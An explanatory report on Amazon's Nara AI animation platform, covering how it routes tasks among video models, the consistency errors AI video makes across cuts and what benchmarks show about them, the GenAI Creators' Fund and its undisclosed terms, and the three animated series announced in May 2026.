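Fine-tuning needs a good general model to start from, and Amazon no longer prioritizes its existing image and video generators. At the end of July 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had begun phasing out most of the Nova family, including Reel, Canvas and the high-end models Premier and Omni. Business Insider had reported the story first. Existing customers will continue to receive support, in what some staff call "keep the lights on" mode. Amazon moved resources to a new group, Frontier Model Research, led by Pieter Abbeel, which was supposed to have one new flagship model ready for re:Invent.

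AWS launched an open-weight AI model at the conference, but it is unclear whether this was Abbeel's flagship model. No replacement for Reel or Canvas is publicly known.

No public source ties either model to Nara, despite their similar names. The closest connection is the *Picchu* experiment, since the makers of that film went on to make *Flicker*. If Nara did depend on Canvas or Reel, its engineers will eventually have to replace them and train every character again, because a LoRA file works only with the model it was trained on or a very closely related one. If Nara never used them, Amazon's own models for it started from something else. AI Studios may have trained a general video model itself, but fine-tuning another developer's open model would be much cheaper and seems more likely for a small division.

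### Choosing a model for each task

Amazon describes Nara as "model-agnostic", meaning it doesn't depend on any one model, and says it "routes each task to the optimal AI model". Routing can help because models have different strengths. One may be good at faces but poor at water, while another may accept a depth map but produce only short clips. Routing could also split a single shot among several models, with one generating the movement and another sharpening the result.

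A router should choose a model based on whether the artist supplies text, a drawing or existing footage, how long the shot is, what style it should have, whether anybody speaks, and whether the clip is a rough sketch or a final picture. Some requirements rule models out immediately. For example, repairing one sleeve requires a model that accepts a mask, and a producer may forbid sending unreleased footage to another company's servers. The router then has to weigh the quality, cost and delay of the remaining models.

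Suppose three models can draw the hen's fall. Model A is an expensive outside model, model B is a cheap and fast one, and model C is an in-house model with a LoRA file for the hen. All the numbers here are invented. Reviewing a clip takes five minutes of a supervisor's time, at a dollar a minute. Each minute of waiting costs 20 cents, since the artist can do something else in the meantime. If a fraction p of a model's clips pass review, the team needs 1/p attempts on average to get a usable one. The expected cost of an approved shot is then

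(price of a clip + $5 + $0.20 × minutes of waiting) ÷ p

In the formula, p reflects quality and depends on the purpose of the shot. Supervisors will approve almost any recognisable hen for previs but reject most clips intended as final pictures.

| Model | Price per clip | Wait | Final clips approved | Cost per approved final shot | Previs clips approved | Cost per approved previs shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
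| A | $4.00 | 3 min | 25% | $38.40 | 90% | $10.67 |
| B | $0.50 | 1 min | 10% | $57.00 | 80% | $7.13 |
| C | $2.00 | 6 min | 40% | $20.50 | 90% | $9.11 |

The router should choose C for the final picture and B for previs. B has the cheapest clips, but it would be the most expensive for the final picture because the supervisor would have to review ten clips on average to find a good one. The choice depends on p. If only 20 per cent of C's final clips passed, an approved shot from C would cost $41 and A would be the better choice. The formula also underestimates the cost of using a model that cannot draw splashing water at all, since trying again won't help.

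A router can estimate p from past reviews, and Nara would have the data if it records which clips supervisors approve. But if the router always picks the model with the best record, it gets no new data on the others, so it would have to send them some work from time to time, especially after a developer releases a new version. It would also have to account for neighbouring shots. If the best model for the close-up and the best model for the wide shot give the hen different feathers, the scene may look better with one decent model for both.

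Amazon has not published how Nara chooses among models or said what it means by "optimal". The Decoder reports only that each task goes to the model that fits best. The router might be a trained model, a production agent that reads the request, or a list of rules that an engineer updates by hand. A hand-updated list would be sensible for a platform with few users.

Artists may also choose models themselves. In September Amazon advertised "a choice of AI tools in one place" and said creators could use all the available tools there. It didn't mention automatic routing, but it may just have been simplifying for a general audience. The live-action creative executives' duties include testing and documenting new generative models, so people probably decide which models are worth having before any software chooses among them.

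### "Compounding intelligence"

Amazon has not explained what accumulates in the "compounding intelligence" that is supposed to make each production faster than the last. These are the likeliest candidates:

| What could carry over | Where it would help | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Character designs, 3D models and LoRA files | Sequels and spin-offs | LoRA files stop working when the underlying model changes |
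| Records of which model suited which task | Productions in a similar style | New versions make old records less reliable |
| Prompts and settings that worked | Productions using the same models | The same prompt can give a different result in a new version |
| Shots that models got wrong, kept as tests | Every later model | Engineers have to keep adding harder ones |
| Software connections, and methods such as the link to character rigs in *Flicker* | Most 3D animation | Someone has to maintain them |
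| Approved and rejected clips, used as training data | Possibly every production | Outside owners may refuse |
| The experience of artists and engineers | Whatever they work on next | They may leave |

Most of these would save time on a later production, but studios have always saved time this way. A second season of an ordinary cartoon is also easier than the first, because the designs and sets already exist. Some of the gains specific to AI would shrink as models change, which they do every few months.

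Training models on approved and rejected clips would come closest to compounding in the strict sense, because better models would help artists finish more shots, and the reviews of those shots would provide data for training still better models. The Prime Video job advertisement for a scientist mentions "post-training alignment", which can include adjusting a model to match people's preferences. But Amazon has not said that it trains models on the decisions of Nara's users, and a company like BuzzFeed might not want its rejected clips used to improve another company's series.

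The first three series cannot settle the question, because their teams made the pilots during the same beta. A better test would compare how the hours of work per finished minute change from the first season to the second in a series made with Nara and in a similar series made without it. Amazon has published no such figures.

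## Which errors of AI video is it meant to fix, and does it fix them?

In the press release that TV Technology reproduced, Amazon says Nara solves "character consistency, smooth motion between shots, and cross-shot continuity". Cheng complains more broadly that AI models do not follow directions. These are real problems, and researchers measured most of them in 2026. Researchers also published several methods for reducing these errors, and most of the methods would fit into Nara. But Amazon has not published an error rate for the platform, so nobody outside the company can tell how well it works.

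### What goes wrong at a cut

Inconsistent characters are the easiest error to notice. For example, the hen in the yellow raincoat might have a short orange beak as she runs for the bus and a longer one when she sits in the puddle after the cut. Viewers notice much smaller changes in human faces, and the actor can look like a different person. If a model generates the two clips separately from text, the clips share only the description, and "a hen in a yellow raincoat" fits many different hens. A longer description narrows the choice, but words cannot specify the exact curve of a beak.

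Unusual characters are probably even harder to keep consistent. ETCentric's *Consistency Is Key* describes this problem in *The Bends*, a short film from the University of Southern California whose hero is a blobfish. The film-makers had to keep both its odd body and its surroundings the same from shot to shot. Video models have presumably been trained on far more examples of ordinary fish than of blobfish, and on few examples of walking cupcakes.

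The second error is rough motion between shots. Amazon's wording refers to movement across a cut, although The Decoder's paraphrase, "choppy motion", sounds like jerky movement within a clip. Editors often cut in the middle of a movement because viewers following it hardly notice the cut. If the hen's foot leaves the ground in the wide shot, the close-up has to begin with the foot in the air, moving in the same direction at the same speed. A separately generated close-up may begin with the foot on the ground, or with the hen running at half the speed. Giving the model the last frame of the previous clip only partly helps, since a still shows where the foot is but not how fast it is moving.

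Broken continuity affects everything else in the scene. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of video systems that use AI agents, distinguishes a character's identity, which stays fixed, from the state of the story, which changes. Once the hen has fallen into the puddle, her raincoat has to stay wet until she dries it. A reference picture of the dry raincoat can make the model more likely to show it dry too soon, because the model may copy the picture too faithfully.

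Positions also have to match between shots, and shots that look fine on their own can still fail to match. When filming a conversation, film-makers usually follow the 180-degree rule: they keep the camera on one side of an imaginary line between the two speakers, so that one always faces right and the other left. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *PersonaShot* that models often break this rule, and that characters look in the wrong direction, change places or handle objects that return to an earlier state.

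Some test results also support Cheng's complaint about direction. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 video systems on requests for particular camera angles and movements. On a scale of 0 to 100, the systems scored 76 for an eye-level view and 74 for a still camera, but only 27 for a tracking shot, in which the camera travels with its subject, and 14 for a tilted angle. When they got a request wrong, they mostly produced a still camera, a wider view or an eye-level one, so a director who asks for an unusual shot will usually get a more ordinary one.

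Part of the cause is how developers prepare training footage. Huang and colleagues explain that developers usually split the footage at every cut and train the model on the separate pieces. The developers of one model, HunyuanVideo-1.5, also removed any remaining clips that contained a transition. Footage prepared this way contains very few examples of what stays the same across a cut.

### How many errors an episode can contain

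An episode has many shots, so a model that keeps a character intact in 95 per cent of them will probably still produce some faulty ones. If each shot succeeds with probability p, an episode of n shots has n(1 − p) faulty shots on average, and the chance that it has none is pⁿ. The rates in this table are assumptions, and the calculation treats the shots as independent.

| Shots with the character intact | Average faulty shots in a 150-shot episode | Chance that an episode has none | Chance that a ten-episode season has none |
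|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.5 | 0.05% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 1.5 | 22% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 0.15 | 86% | 22% |
| 99.99% | 0.015 | 98.5% | 86% |

In practice, errors cluster. A model that cannot draw the hen from behind will probably fail in every shot that shows her from behind. For the same average number of errors per episode, clustering produces more episodes with no errors and a few with many.

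*SEAM* (2026) describes a system that tracks continuity in the short dramas that the company CreativeFitting makes commercially with AI. Directors accepted 96.5 per cent of 201 shots and rejected seven. At that rate, a 150-shot episode would have about five rejected shots, and about one episode in 200 would have none. Directors can reject a shot for many reasons, though, so this rate does not measure character consistency.

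Careful review can greatly reduce the number of faulty shots that reach the audience, even if the model itself doesn't improve. Suppose a model generates 10,000 shots, 500 of them faulty, and a reviewer catches 98 per cent of the faulty ones. Ten remain, so review cuts the share of faulty shots from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If the reviewer catches only 80 per cent, 100 remain, and a 150-shot episode contains about 1.6 faulty shots on average.

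### Ways to keep shots consistent

The simplest remedy is to give the model a reference image along with the text. The model converts the image into tokens and uses them to generate the clip, so the shape of the beak comes from a picture instead of a description. In a trial of *AnimAgents* (2025), a system that helps animators with early designs and storyboards, one participant uploaded reference sheets and found that the results matched "surprisingly well". But the trial also found that directors of original animation insist on the higher standard of full consistency.

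Many systems use a frame from the previous shot as the reference for the next, so errors build up as they do when someone photocopies a photocopy. If every shot adds a small random error of about the same size, the typical error after 100 shots is ten times that of one shot, because random errors add up with the square root of their number. If every shot instead refers to the original design, the typical error stays the size of one shot's error.

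A film made from text alone has no original character design, so *GroundShot* (Lai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that creates one during generation. The software predicts which shot will show each character most clearly and generates that shot first, even if it comes late in the story. It then cuts the character out of the picture, checks that the cut-out is sharp and complete, and uses it as the reference for the other shots. Finally, it puts the shots back in story order. Studios whose artists have already drawn the character from several sides can skip most of this.

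Fine-tuning a model on a character goes further than giving it a picture, but it also has limits. In tests for *PrevizWhiz* (2026), a tool for planning scenes with rough 3D models, LoRA fine-tuning files for individual characters improved close-ups. The characters often looked worse in wide shots or when they were partly hidden, and using several characters at once made generation much slower. An important prop might also need a LoRA file.

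To control movement, artists can give the model a guide for every frame, such as a depth map or the character's skeleton. *SCAIL* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a reference image determines the character's appearance and a video provides the motion. Software finds the skeleton in the video, and the model draws the character in the same poses. A flat skeleton may not show whether an arm is in front of the body or behind it, which is a good reason to use 3D poses, as *SCAIL* does. Hens and cupcakes also have very different proportions from people. Animate-X, an earlier system that *SCAIL* discusses, deals with this by varying the skeletons' proportions during training.

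A full 3D scene is probably the best remedy for rough motion. An animator can animate the hen's fall once and place two cameras around it, so the foot in the close-up continues exactly where the wide shot left off. Furniture also stays in place, because both cameras film the same scene. *SpriteStage* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to longer stories by saving the state of the 3D world at the end of each scene and starting the next scene from it.

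But 3D guides control position and shape better than surface details, and they did not stop the drift in *Flicker* by themselves.

Another remedy is to generate several shots together. Many video models use a mechanism called attention, which lets each part of a clip use information from every other part. If a model generates two shots in one run, it can base the hen in the second on the hen in the first. But the computation for attention grows with the square of the clip's length, so ten shots generated together need about 100 times as much as one shot, compared with ten times as much if they are generated separately. *HoloCine*, one of the systems in the *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* survey, reduces this computation by connecting all the frames within each shot but only some of the information between shots.

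Keeping shots consistent when they are generated at different times requires some form of memory outside the model. The research system StoryMem stores whole frames from earlier shots, which preserve the look of a room well but don't separate the character from the furniture. Lai and colleagues store a separate picture for each character, object and place. *SEAM* instead changes the written storyboard. It records each shot's visual state, links shots that share a character, place or moment, and adds the relevant facts to the next prompt. A system could use this method to keep the raincoat wet in later shots. The facts are text, so they remain useful when a studio replaces the video model.

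Finally, software can check each shot and regenerate the bad ones. In GroundShot, a language model that can read images compares frames from the new clip with the script and the reference pictures. It identifies faults, such as an extra character or the wrong clothes, and the software chooses a suitable fix. The software may use a stronger reference for a changed face, or start from different noise for distorted movement. If no version passes after a few attempts, the software keeps the best one.

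Automatic checking is the weak point. Wang and colleagues trained models to judge the clips in PersonaShot. When human experts rated one sequence above another, these models agreed with them only 70 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. In MSBench, the correlation between automatic and human ratings was 0.90 for transitions but only 0.46 for the consistency of characters and objects. Human reviewers therefore remain necessary, as Amazon seems to accept. Its advertisement for live-action creative executives made them responsible for "visual continuity" in all AI-generated content.

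Amazon has disclosed enough about Nara to show which of these remedies it could use, though not which ones it does use.

| Remedy | Errors it mainly reduces | Would Nara's design permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference images | Inconsistent characters | Yes, with any model that accepts them |
| Character-specific fine-tuning | Inconsistent characters | Yes, for models that Amazon can train |
| Depth, pose or a 3D scene | Rough motion, changing layouts, ignored directions | Yes, if the connections to Maya, Blender and Unreal Engine carry this data and the model accepts it |
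| Generating shots together | All of them, within one clip | Only if Nara includes a model that can do it |
| Shared memory | Inconsistent characters, broken continuity | Yes; agents that carry "creative context" would need something similar |
| Checking and regeneration | Whatever the checker can detect | Yes, but Amazon has described automatic tests only for new versions of models, not for individual shots |

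Amazon's researchers were working on the problem before AI Studios existed. By July 2025, Prime Video was advertising for a scientist to work on an AI animation platform, with duties that included keeping characters' appearance and movement consistent. Amazon's advertisement for a lead scientist also lists "3D/4D scene and character generation", which probably means 3D scenes that move, since the fourth dimension is time.

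### How the best models score

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how well video models perform without Nara. For MSBench, Huang and colleagues wrote 300 short scripts with 822 shots in total, specifying when each shot begins, what it shows, what the camera does and how the shot leads into the next. The videos last 4, 8 or 15 seconds. The table shows results for the 250 shorter scripts, on a scale of 0 to 100. The score for characters and objects covers shape, colour and clothing, with faces scored separately.

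| System | Overall | Characters and objects | Faces | Backgrounds | Camera directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 79.6 | 94.1 | 78.3 | 86.1 | 58.1 |
| MiniMax H3 | 78.9 | 93.1 | 65.3 | 88.6 | 56.2 |
| Kling 3.0 | 74.3 | 92.0 | 58.6 | 85.8 | 57.8 |
| Veo 3.1 | 71.1 | 91.3 | 57.9 | 88.7 | 39.5 |
| VideoGen-of-Thought | 60.0 | 47.4 | 48.1 | 41.6 | 42.1 |

These scores are ratings of similarity or accuracy, so a 94 does not mean that 94 per cent of shots were faultless. VideoGen-of-Thought generates its shots separately, and its characters, objects and backgrounds were the least consistent of all 14 systems. The other four can generate several shots from one prompt, but they still had trouble with faces and often did not follow camera directions.

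Some of the failures matter little to a studio. Kling 3.0 turned more than 90 per cent of the requested dissolves and other gradual transitions into hard cuts, but an editor can add a dissolve in seconds. A wrong camera angle is more serious, because someone has to make the shot again.

Wang and colleagues tested longer sequences in PersonaShot, with about 1,000 examples averaging 5.3 shots. They scored the results from 0 to 1 on 16 measures, covering picture quality, physical continuity, emotion and the conventions of film editing. Seedance had the highest overall score, 0.793, when given a separate prompt for each shot. It did well at keeping objects in the right state (0.928) and fairly well at following the 180-degree rule (0.818), but worse at keeping a character's identity (0.673) and keeping facial movements coherent over time (0.562). Another system, ShotStream, scored 0.994 for picture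 quality but only 0.601 overall, so good picture quality is weak evidence that one shot will match the next.

*EntityBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the length of an episode. It has 140 scripts built from existing films or series, with up to 50 shots each. A character may disappear for dozens of shots before returning, and characters become less consistent the longer they are absent. The researchers' own system, EntityMem, prepares and checks a reference picture of each character before it generates any video. On a scale of 0 to 1, it scored 0.406 for keeping faces accurate across shots, compared with 0.226 for StoryMem.

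Much of that gain seems to come from drawing the right person, since an appearance that did not match the script counted as zero. In a separate comparison of episodes for which both systems had a score, the two were nearly tied on character consistency. EntityMem also did slightly worse than StoryMem at keeping objects consistent, so a memory that helps with characters may not help with objects.

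None of these benchmarks tests the best models over a full episode, which is what Amazon wants to make. MSBench and PersonaShot include leading commercial models but test only short sequences. EntityBench has sequences of up to 50 shots but tests only open research systems.

### Can a single model do it?

Amazon claims that no single model can solve these problems. The best evidence for this comes from Lai and colleagues, who ran the same video models with and without GroundShot. Without it, each model generated shots in story order and used the previous shot as its reference. They scored how closely each character, object or place matched its first clear appearance.

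| Video model | Without GroundShot | With GroundShot |
|---|---|---|
| Vidu | 0.346 | 0.426 |
| Kling | 0.355 | 0.414 |
| Phantom | 0.301 | 0.376 |

All three models improved by between 17 and 25 per cent. The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, using Vidu as the model. Without separate pictures of characters and objects, the score fell from 0.426 to 0.332, below that of the simple version. Generating the shots in story order lowered it to 0.355, and removing the automatic checks and repairs lowered it to 0.387. The software around a model clearly matters, although the gain might have been smaller against a stronger simple version.

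*Manga2Animate* (2026), which turns comic pages into animation, supports the same conclusion. It attributes its improvement to the script, storyboard and review process because the improvement persisted when the researchers changed the image or video model.

These results support only part of Amazon's claim. GroundShot uses several AI models, including language models that plan and check the shots, but it doesn't need to switch between the video models Vidu and Kling. The gain comes from good references and checking. The experiments don't test whether sending different shots to different video models helps, and doing so could make consistency worse.

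The newest video models can also do some of this work without help. Kling 2.6 produced the requested number of shots in about 28 per cent of the MSBench videos, and Kling 3.0 did so in 95 per cent. A single model may now be enough for a scene of two or three shots, if someone reviews the result.

An episode is still too long to generate in one clip. If its 150 shots last four seconds each, it runs for ten minutes, and a model that generates 15 seconds at a time needs at least 40 clips. The model can't keep things consistent across the 39 joins between those clips, about a quarter of all the cuts in the episode, by generating both sides together. The hen also has to look the same in all 40 clips. Amazon's claim therefore holds for full episodes, at least with the models in these tests. It is less convincing for short scenes, and longer clips would weaken it further.

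### No published error rate

Amazon has not published figures on how often Nara makes these errors, how many shots pass at the first attempt, how many attempts an approved shot takes, or how many hours artists spend on repairs. The closest it has come to reporting a result is a vague report of less drift in *Flicker*.

Amazon presumably has some internal measurements from testing new model versions. It also expected the programme manager for live action to track how many creators use the platform, how much they produce and how reliably it runs. All three measures could be good even if artists had to repair half the shots by hand.

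Finished episodes cannot show whether Nara fixes these errors either, because artists correct any that remain before viewers see them. Lai and colleagues' experiment suggests a better test. Amazon could give two teams the same script and video model, let only one team use Nara, and count each team's rejected shots and hours of repair.

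## Who can use it, and what does the GenAI Creators' Fund give them?

Only Amazon could run that test, because outsiders cannot rent or try Nara. According to the May press release, which TV Series Finale's *Cupcake & Friends, Love Diana Music Hunters, Punky Duck* largely reproduces, the only users are Amazon MGM Studios and the creators it selects for the GenAI Creators' Fund. Amazon has announced no price, and I found no sign-up page or waiting list.

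Amazon has not said whether an outside compositor on one of its productions gets an account, though a live-action series employs many freelancers and often several effects companies. It is also unclear how the rule applied to the three outsiders whom Reuters named in February, months before Amazon announced the fund. Presumably Amazon counts people who work on its own productions as part of the studio.

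Nothing suggests that the rule had changed by early December 2026. The newest official description, Amazon's September account of *Flicker*, calls the tools "a production service" and says that creators can use all of them in one place, but it doesn't specify which creators. It also gives no price or launch date and doesn't mention the fund, though the word "service" could hint at a wider release because AWS also uses it for the products it sells.

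If Amazon opened Nara to everyone, people might use its in-house models, which were trained on Amazon's own films and series, to make pictures that look like those films. Amazon would also need permission to resell the outside models, many more support staff, and a reason to share the platform with rival studios. AWS could avoid some of these problems by selling the shared workspace without the in-house models, but it hasn't announced a plan to do so.

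### Three groups, three offers

The release describes the fund as a source of money and professional AI tools for established film-makers, digital creators and technology startups, but the offer is different for each group.

| Group | What Amazon offers | Does the group get Nara? |
|---|---|---|
| Professional film-makers | Help in developing workflows that use generative AI | Almost certainly |
| Creators with very large online audiences but no access to professional tools | Grants for proofs of concept and shorts | Almost certainly |
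| Startups that make production tools | Advice from Amazon MGM Studios and AWS, and tests of their technology in real film-making | Unclear |

For example, a director who wants AI-generated crowds in a battle scene might need help deciding when to generate them, who approves them and how they reach the compositor. A proof of concept is a small sample, perhaps a single scene, that shows whether an idea or technique works before anyone pays for the whole production.

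The test may be more useful to a startup than money. Suppose a company sells a program that matches actors' lip movements to a dubbed voice. Its demo shows one person facing the camera in good light. In a real episode, the actor may turn away, eat or walk through smoke, and the program has to return every frame in the original colours so that a compositor can put the new mouth back into the shot. Startups have trouble getting such footage because studios rarely share unreleased episodes.

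None of the three offers mentions Nara, and the access rule refers only to "creators", which may not include startups. Press reports went further than the release. AfroTech wrote that recipients will use Nara, and The Decoder wrote that all three groups get money and access to the platform. TheWrap wrote that startups would get "the same service" as digital creators, which would mean grants. These reports are probably right about film-makers and digital creators, but nothing in the release supports their claims about startups.

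The first recipients don't fit neatly into the groups. Jorge Gutierrez, who withdrew two days after the announcement, is a professional film-maker. BuzzFeed Studios is a company. Albie Hecht of pocket.watch, which works with YouTube stars, was once president of entertainment at Nickelodeon. Diana, the YouTube star on whom Hecht's series is based, has a huge audience, but the release credits Hecht as the creator. Amazon didn't name any startups or any independent YouTubers working without professional tools.

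A "creator" can also be a company rather than the artist who invented a character. 80 Level's *Amazon Greenlights Three Animated Series Created With AI* names the artist Loryn Brantz as the creator of Cuppy, the cupcake, while the release credits the series to BuzzFeed Studios. In such cases, the company may receive the grant and the access, and the artist may get only what the company agrees to pass on.

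### How the first creators got in

Amazon announced the fund and its first three series on the same day, so it must have chosen them without a public call for applications. The best clue to how it chose them is Gutierrez's statement in Cartoon Brew's *Amazon Unveils Its First GenAI Animation Projects* that *Punky Duck* went from first pitch to greenlight, the decision to produce it, in two months. Amazon had therefore heard the pitch by late March. Masunaga reports that making a short in the beta took eight weeks, while The Decoder reports five. If it took eight, Amazon must have let Gutierrez start almost immediately after the pitch.

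The route was probably a pitch to executives, a test film made with Nara, and then a series order. Gutierrez, who had spent years developing projects at older studios, was surprised by how fast it went. But he already had an Emmy and several well-known productions to his name, so we can't infer much from his experience about how an unknown animator would get in.

More teams may have taken part in the beta than the three Amazon announced. Masunaga gives no total, and Amazon has not named any team it turned down or said what a rejected team could do with its film.

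The only criterion implied in the release is a "massive" online audience, which applies to only one of the groups. There is no known application page or second group of recipients, but there is also no clear sign that the fund has closed. After Gutierrez left, an Amazon spokesperson told Masunaga that the company was still excited about it.

### What Amazon gets in return

Cheng told Masunaga that Amazon wanted the fund to support creators who were willing to try the platform and "give us feedback", and to show that storytelling, not technology, drives the work.

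Outside feedback is valuable for any unfinished program because employees learn which buttons to avoid and stop noticing that they do. A visiting director brings an unfamiliar drawing style and asks for something nobody has tested. The deadline also helps, because people who have to finish a film in a few weeks cannot skip the steps that don't work. Amazon learned about such problems from its own crew on *Flicker*, but that crew had one style and Amazon's scientists nearby.

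The fund gives Amazon an early look at new series, although Amazon has not listed this among its aims. Hollywood studios often pay for "first-look" deals, which give them the right to consider a producer's projects before their rivals do. The fund's published terms don't grant Amazon that right, but a team that makes its short on Amazon's platform will probably show it to Amazon first. Amazon can then judge a finished film instead of a script, and it also learns whether the team can work with Nara.

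Creators with large followings may also bring viewers. Masunaga's newsletter reports that *Backrooms*, a $10 million horror film by the 20-year-old YouTuber Kane Parsons, took $81.4 million in the United States and Canada in its opening weekend. The film came from A24, not the fund, and most online creators will never have such a success. But if grants are small, Amazon can afford many failures. For example, if it gave twenty creators $100,000 each and ordered two series, it would have spent $1 million in grants per series, a tenth of the budget of *Backrooms*.

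In the release that TV Technology reproduced, Samira Bakhtiar described the fund as one of the investments AWS is making to build an "ecosystem" for AI-assisted creative work. AWS does not say how it expects to earn the money back. Most likely, it hopes that startups will adapt their tools to its cloud for these tests and keep renting it afterwards. Its sales staff can also show the funded films to other studios.

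### The missing terms

Amazon has not disclosed how much money the fund has, how large each grant is, how many it will award, or how long a recipient can use Nara. It has not published a contract or said who keeps the rights to funded work.

How much the fund helps a creator depends on the size of the grant. If eight people spent eight weeks on a short at $2,500 each per week, their pay would come to $160,000, not counting any computing that Amazon doesn't provide free. A grant of $25,000 would cover less than a sixth of that, so the creator would need savings or another backer. A grant of $250,000 would pay everyone and leave some money for music and sound. Recipients don't normally have to repay a grant, but Cheng also spoke of wanting to "invest in creators", which might mean that Amazon takes a share of the rights or profits, or might just be a friendly way of describing the grants.

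The rights matter even more, especially for a short that Amazon decides not to turn into a series. If Amazon bought the film outright, it could keep the film unreleased, and the creator could not offer it to anyone else. If Amazon bought only an option, the exclusive right to develop the idea for a fixed period, the creator could take it elsewhere when the period ended. Under a licence, the creator would own the film throughout and Amazon would pay to use it. All three arrangements are common in film and television. No public information shows which one applies here, and BuzzFeed may have negotiated better terms than a lone animator could.

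Gutierrez said he would not be making a *Punky Duck* series, and Amazon said it respected the decision, according to *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*. Neither said in those statements who owns the character, so his departure leaves that question open.

### Taking a series out of Nara

If a rival streaming service offered to pay for a second season of the show about the hen in the yellow raincoat, the production would have to leave Nara, because the rival cannot use it. Amazon has not published what users can export, but the types of files involved give some idea of what the production could take with it.

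The drawings and Maya scenes would be the easiest to move, because the artists made them in ordinary programs and only need copies. Finished shots are ordinary video. The hen's LoRA file would be harder to move. If it was made for an open model, the new studio could run that model on its own machines. If it was made for one of Amazon's in-house models, it would be useless without that model, even if Amazon handed the file over. The artists would then have to train a different model on the old drawings, and the hen might look slightly different.

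Nara also records details of the production, such as the director's notes, the prompts, the rejected versions and the order in which people approved things. Most of this is text and pictures, which Amazon could let users download, but another company's agents would need it in a different form. Whatever Nara's "compounding intelligence" had learned from the hen would presumably stay with Amazon and speed up other people's series there.

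Artists would take their experience with them, but some of it would be useless elsewhere. An animator who knows Maya can work at many studios, but a year spent learning which requests Nara's agents handle badly would help only on productions that use Nara.

Economists call this weakness a hold-up problem. Once someone has invested in things that work with only one partner, that partner can offer worse terms. If a rival offers the hen's owner $1 million for the second season and moving would cost the owner $200,000, the offer is worth $800,000 to the owner, and Amazon can keep the series by paying slightly more than that. Each season would add characters and records, so the cost of moving would probably grow. The owner could limit the problem by agreeing on the price of a second season before starting the first, keeping copies of all the original art, and insisting on a right to export the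 rest.

All of this assumes that the creator owns the series. If Amazon owns the hen, the creator cannot take her to a rival, even with a copy of every file. Many people who sell a show to a studio are already in that position, and Nara would hardly make them more dependent. The platform matters more to a company such as pocket.watch, which has an audience for Diana on YouTube independent of Amazon. If it used Nara to train a model of her animated character, it might also want to use that model in other videos.

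Judging by *Castle Walls*, producers can also sell an AI-made series to Amazon without using Nara. Brower (2026), in *Amazon's First AI-Made TV Show; Netflix's Next Film Boss*, describes it as the first fully AI-generated series on a major streaming platform. According to GamesBeat's *Amazon draws on Assassin's Creed lore*, the makers planned the video with their own storyboard software, and a system called AYDNA then generated it. Producers with their own tools can reuse them for another buyer, but they need money to build or license those tools, and perhaps a lot of time. GamesBeat reports that the two episodes were made about two years apart, and that the makers built the first one shot by shot with inpainting, a slow method in which a model redraws selected parts of a picture. An animator who has neither the money nor the time may be better off using Nara, even with poor export rights.

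## What has been made with it, and how was it received?

The three animated series of 27 May 2026 are the only titles that Amazon is known to have linked to Nara by name. *Flicker* was made in a workspace that closely resembles Nara, and Amazon has told job applicants that live-action productions use the platform, without saying which ones. Trade reports differed on whether the three series had already used Nara. Drop Media's *Prime Video orders three animated series* reported that the makers had already developed all three with it, while TV Technology wrote that the production "will use" it. Both are probably right, because the teams made their pilots on the platform and Amazon expected them to make the episodes there too.

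| Series | Who was behind it | Story |
|---|---|---|
| *Cupcake & Friends* | BuzzFeed Studios | A cupcake and her friends run into one problem after another at a sleepover |
| *Love, Diana Music Hunters* | Albie Hecht of pocket.watch | A young K-pop group races through space to Planet Goo, where its concert can save the aliens and bring back their music |
| *Punky Duck* | Jorge Gutierrez, until 29 May | A punk duck and his best friend, Smiley Cat, live in a Los Angeles full of giant monsters, alien invasions and robot criminals |

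All three are for children, and two already had an audience. The cupcake had starred in a BuzzFeed web series, *The Good Advice Cupcake*. Diana is based on Diana Kidisyuk, a 12-year-old whose *Kids Diana Show* is one of the most-followed channels on YouTube, according to Creative Bloq (2026). Only *Punky Duck* was a new idea. Creative Bloq suspected that Amazon regarded the series mainly as a demo for Nara, which is plausible, since Cheng had said that the fund was partly meant to collect feedback on the platform.

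The public had little to judge them by because Amazon released only a few still pictures, which Cartoon Brew's *‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans* counted among the poor-quality AI images that critics were complaining about. A still can look bad, but it can't show whether a character changes after a cut or moves jerkily, which are the errors Nara is supposed to fix. The reactions of late May are therefore good evidence of how people felt about AI animation, but almost no evidence of how well the platform works.

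Cheng told Variety that all the projects involve human actors and voice talent, The Decoder reports. That would still be true if, for example, a person recorded every line in English and software produced the other languages. Localisation was among the tasks Amazon wanted its creative suite to handle, so the question of whether people voice the dubbed versions will come up when the series reach other countries.

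### Five weeks or eight?

The Decoder, citing Variety, reports five weeks for each pilot, while Masunaga reports eight weeks for a short. Amazon has not published a schedule that would reconcile the two figures.

A five-week production fits the timeline better than an eight-week one. Just under nine weeks passed between Gutierrez's first pitch and the greenlight, so eight weeks of production would have left Amazon about five days for all its decisions, while five would have left more than three weeks. Both reports could be correct if the beta lasted eight weeks and the teams spent five of them on production, after learning the software and preparing the story, but this is a guess.

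According to The Decoder, the short schedule was meant to prove that AI production is much faster than traditional production. To show that, Amazon would also have to say how long the films are and how many people made them. For example, ten people working for five weeks put in 50 person-weeks, which is about 4.5 per minute for an eleven-minute episode but 25 per minute for a two-minute sample. The comparison also depends on how much work was done before the schedule began. BuzzFeed had been drawing its cupcake for years, so that team could begin with a finished design, while a team with a new character would first have to invent one.

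### *Punky Duck*, Wednesday to Friday

Gutierrez was the best-known animator of the three. He directed *The Book of Life* and created *El Tigre* for Nickelodeon and *Maya and the Three* for Netflix. His admirers know him for a handmade look and for defending other artists. On 27 May, he and the other creators urged artists to learn to use AI while on stage at AI on the Lot. *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects* quotes him as saying that "the secret sauce is humans" and that "crappy AI slop will make original things look more original."

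That audience liked what it heard, but the response online was overwhelmingly hostile, and Gutierrez soon had to explain himself. He told Cartoon Brew that the series was a big experiment, that he would be "as cautious as possible with AI", and that his goal was "artists driving tech, and not the other way around". He also had a more practical reason, which was that the company was willing to pay for an original series almost immediately.

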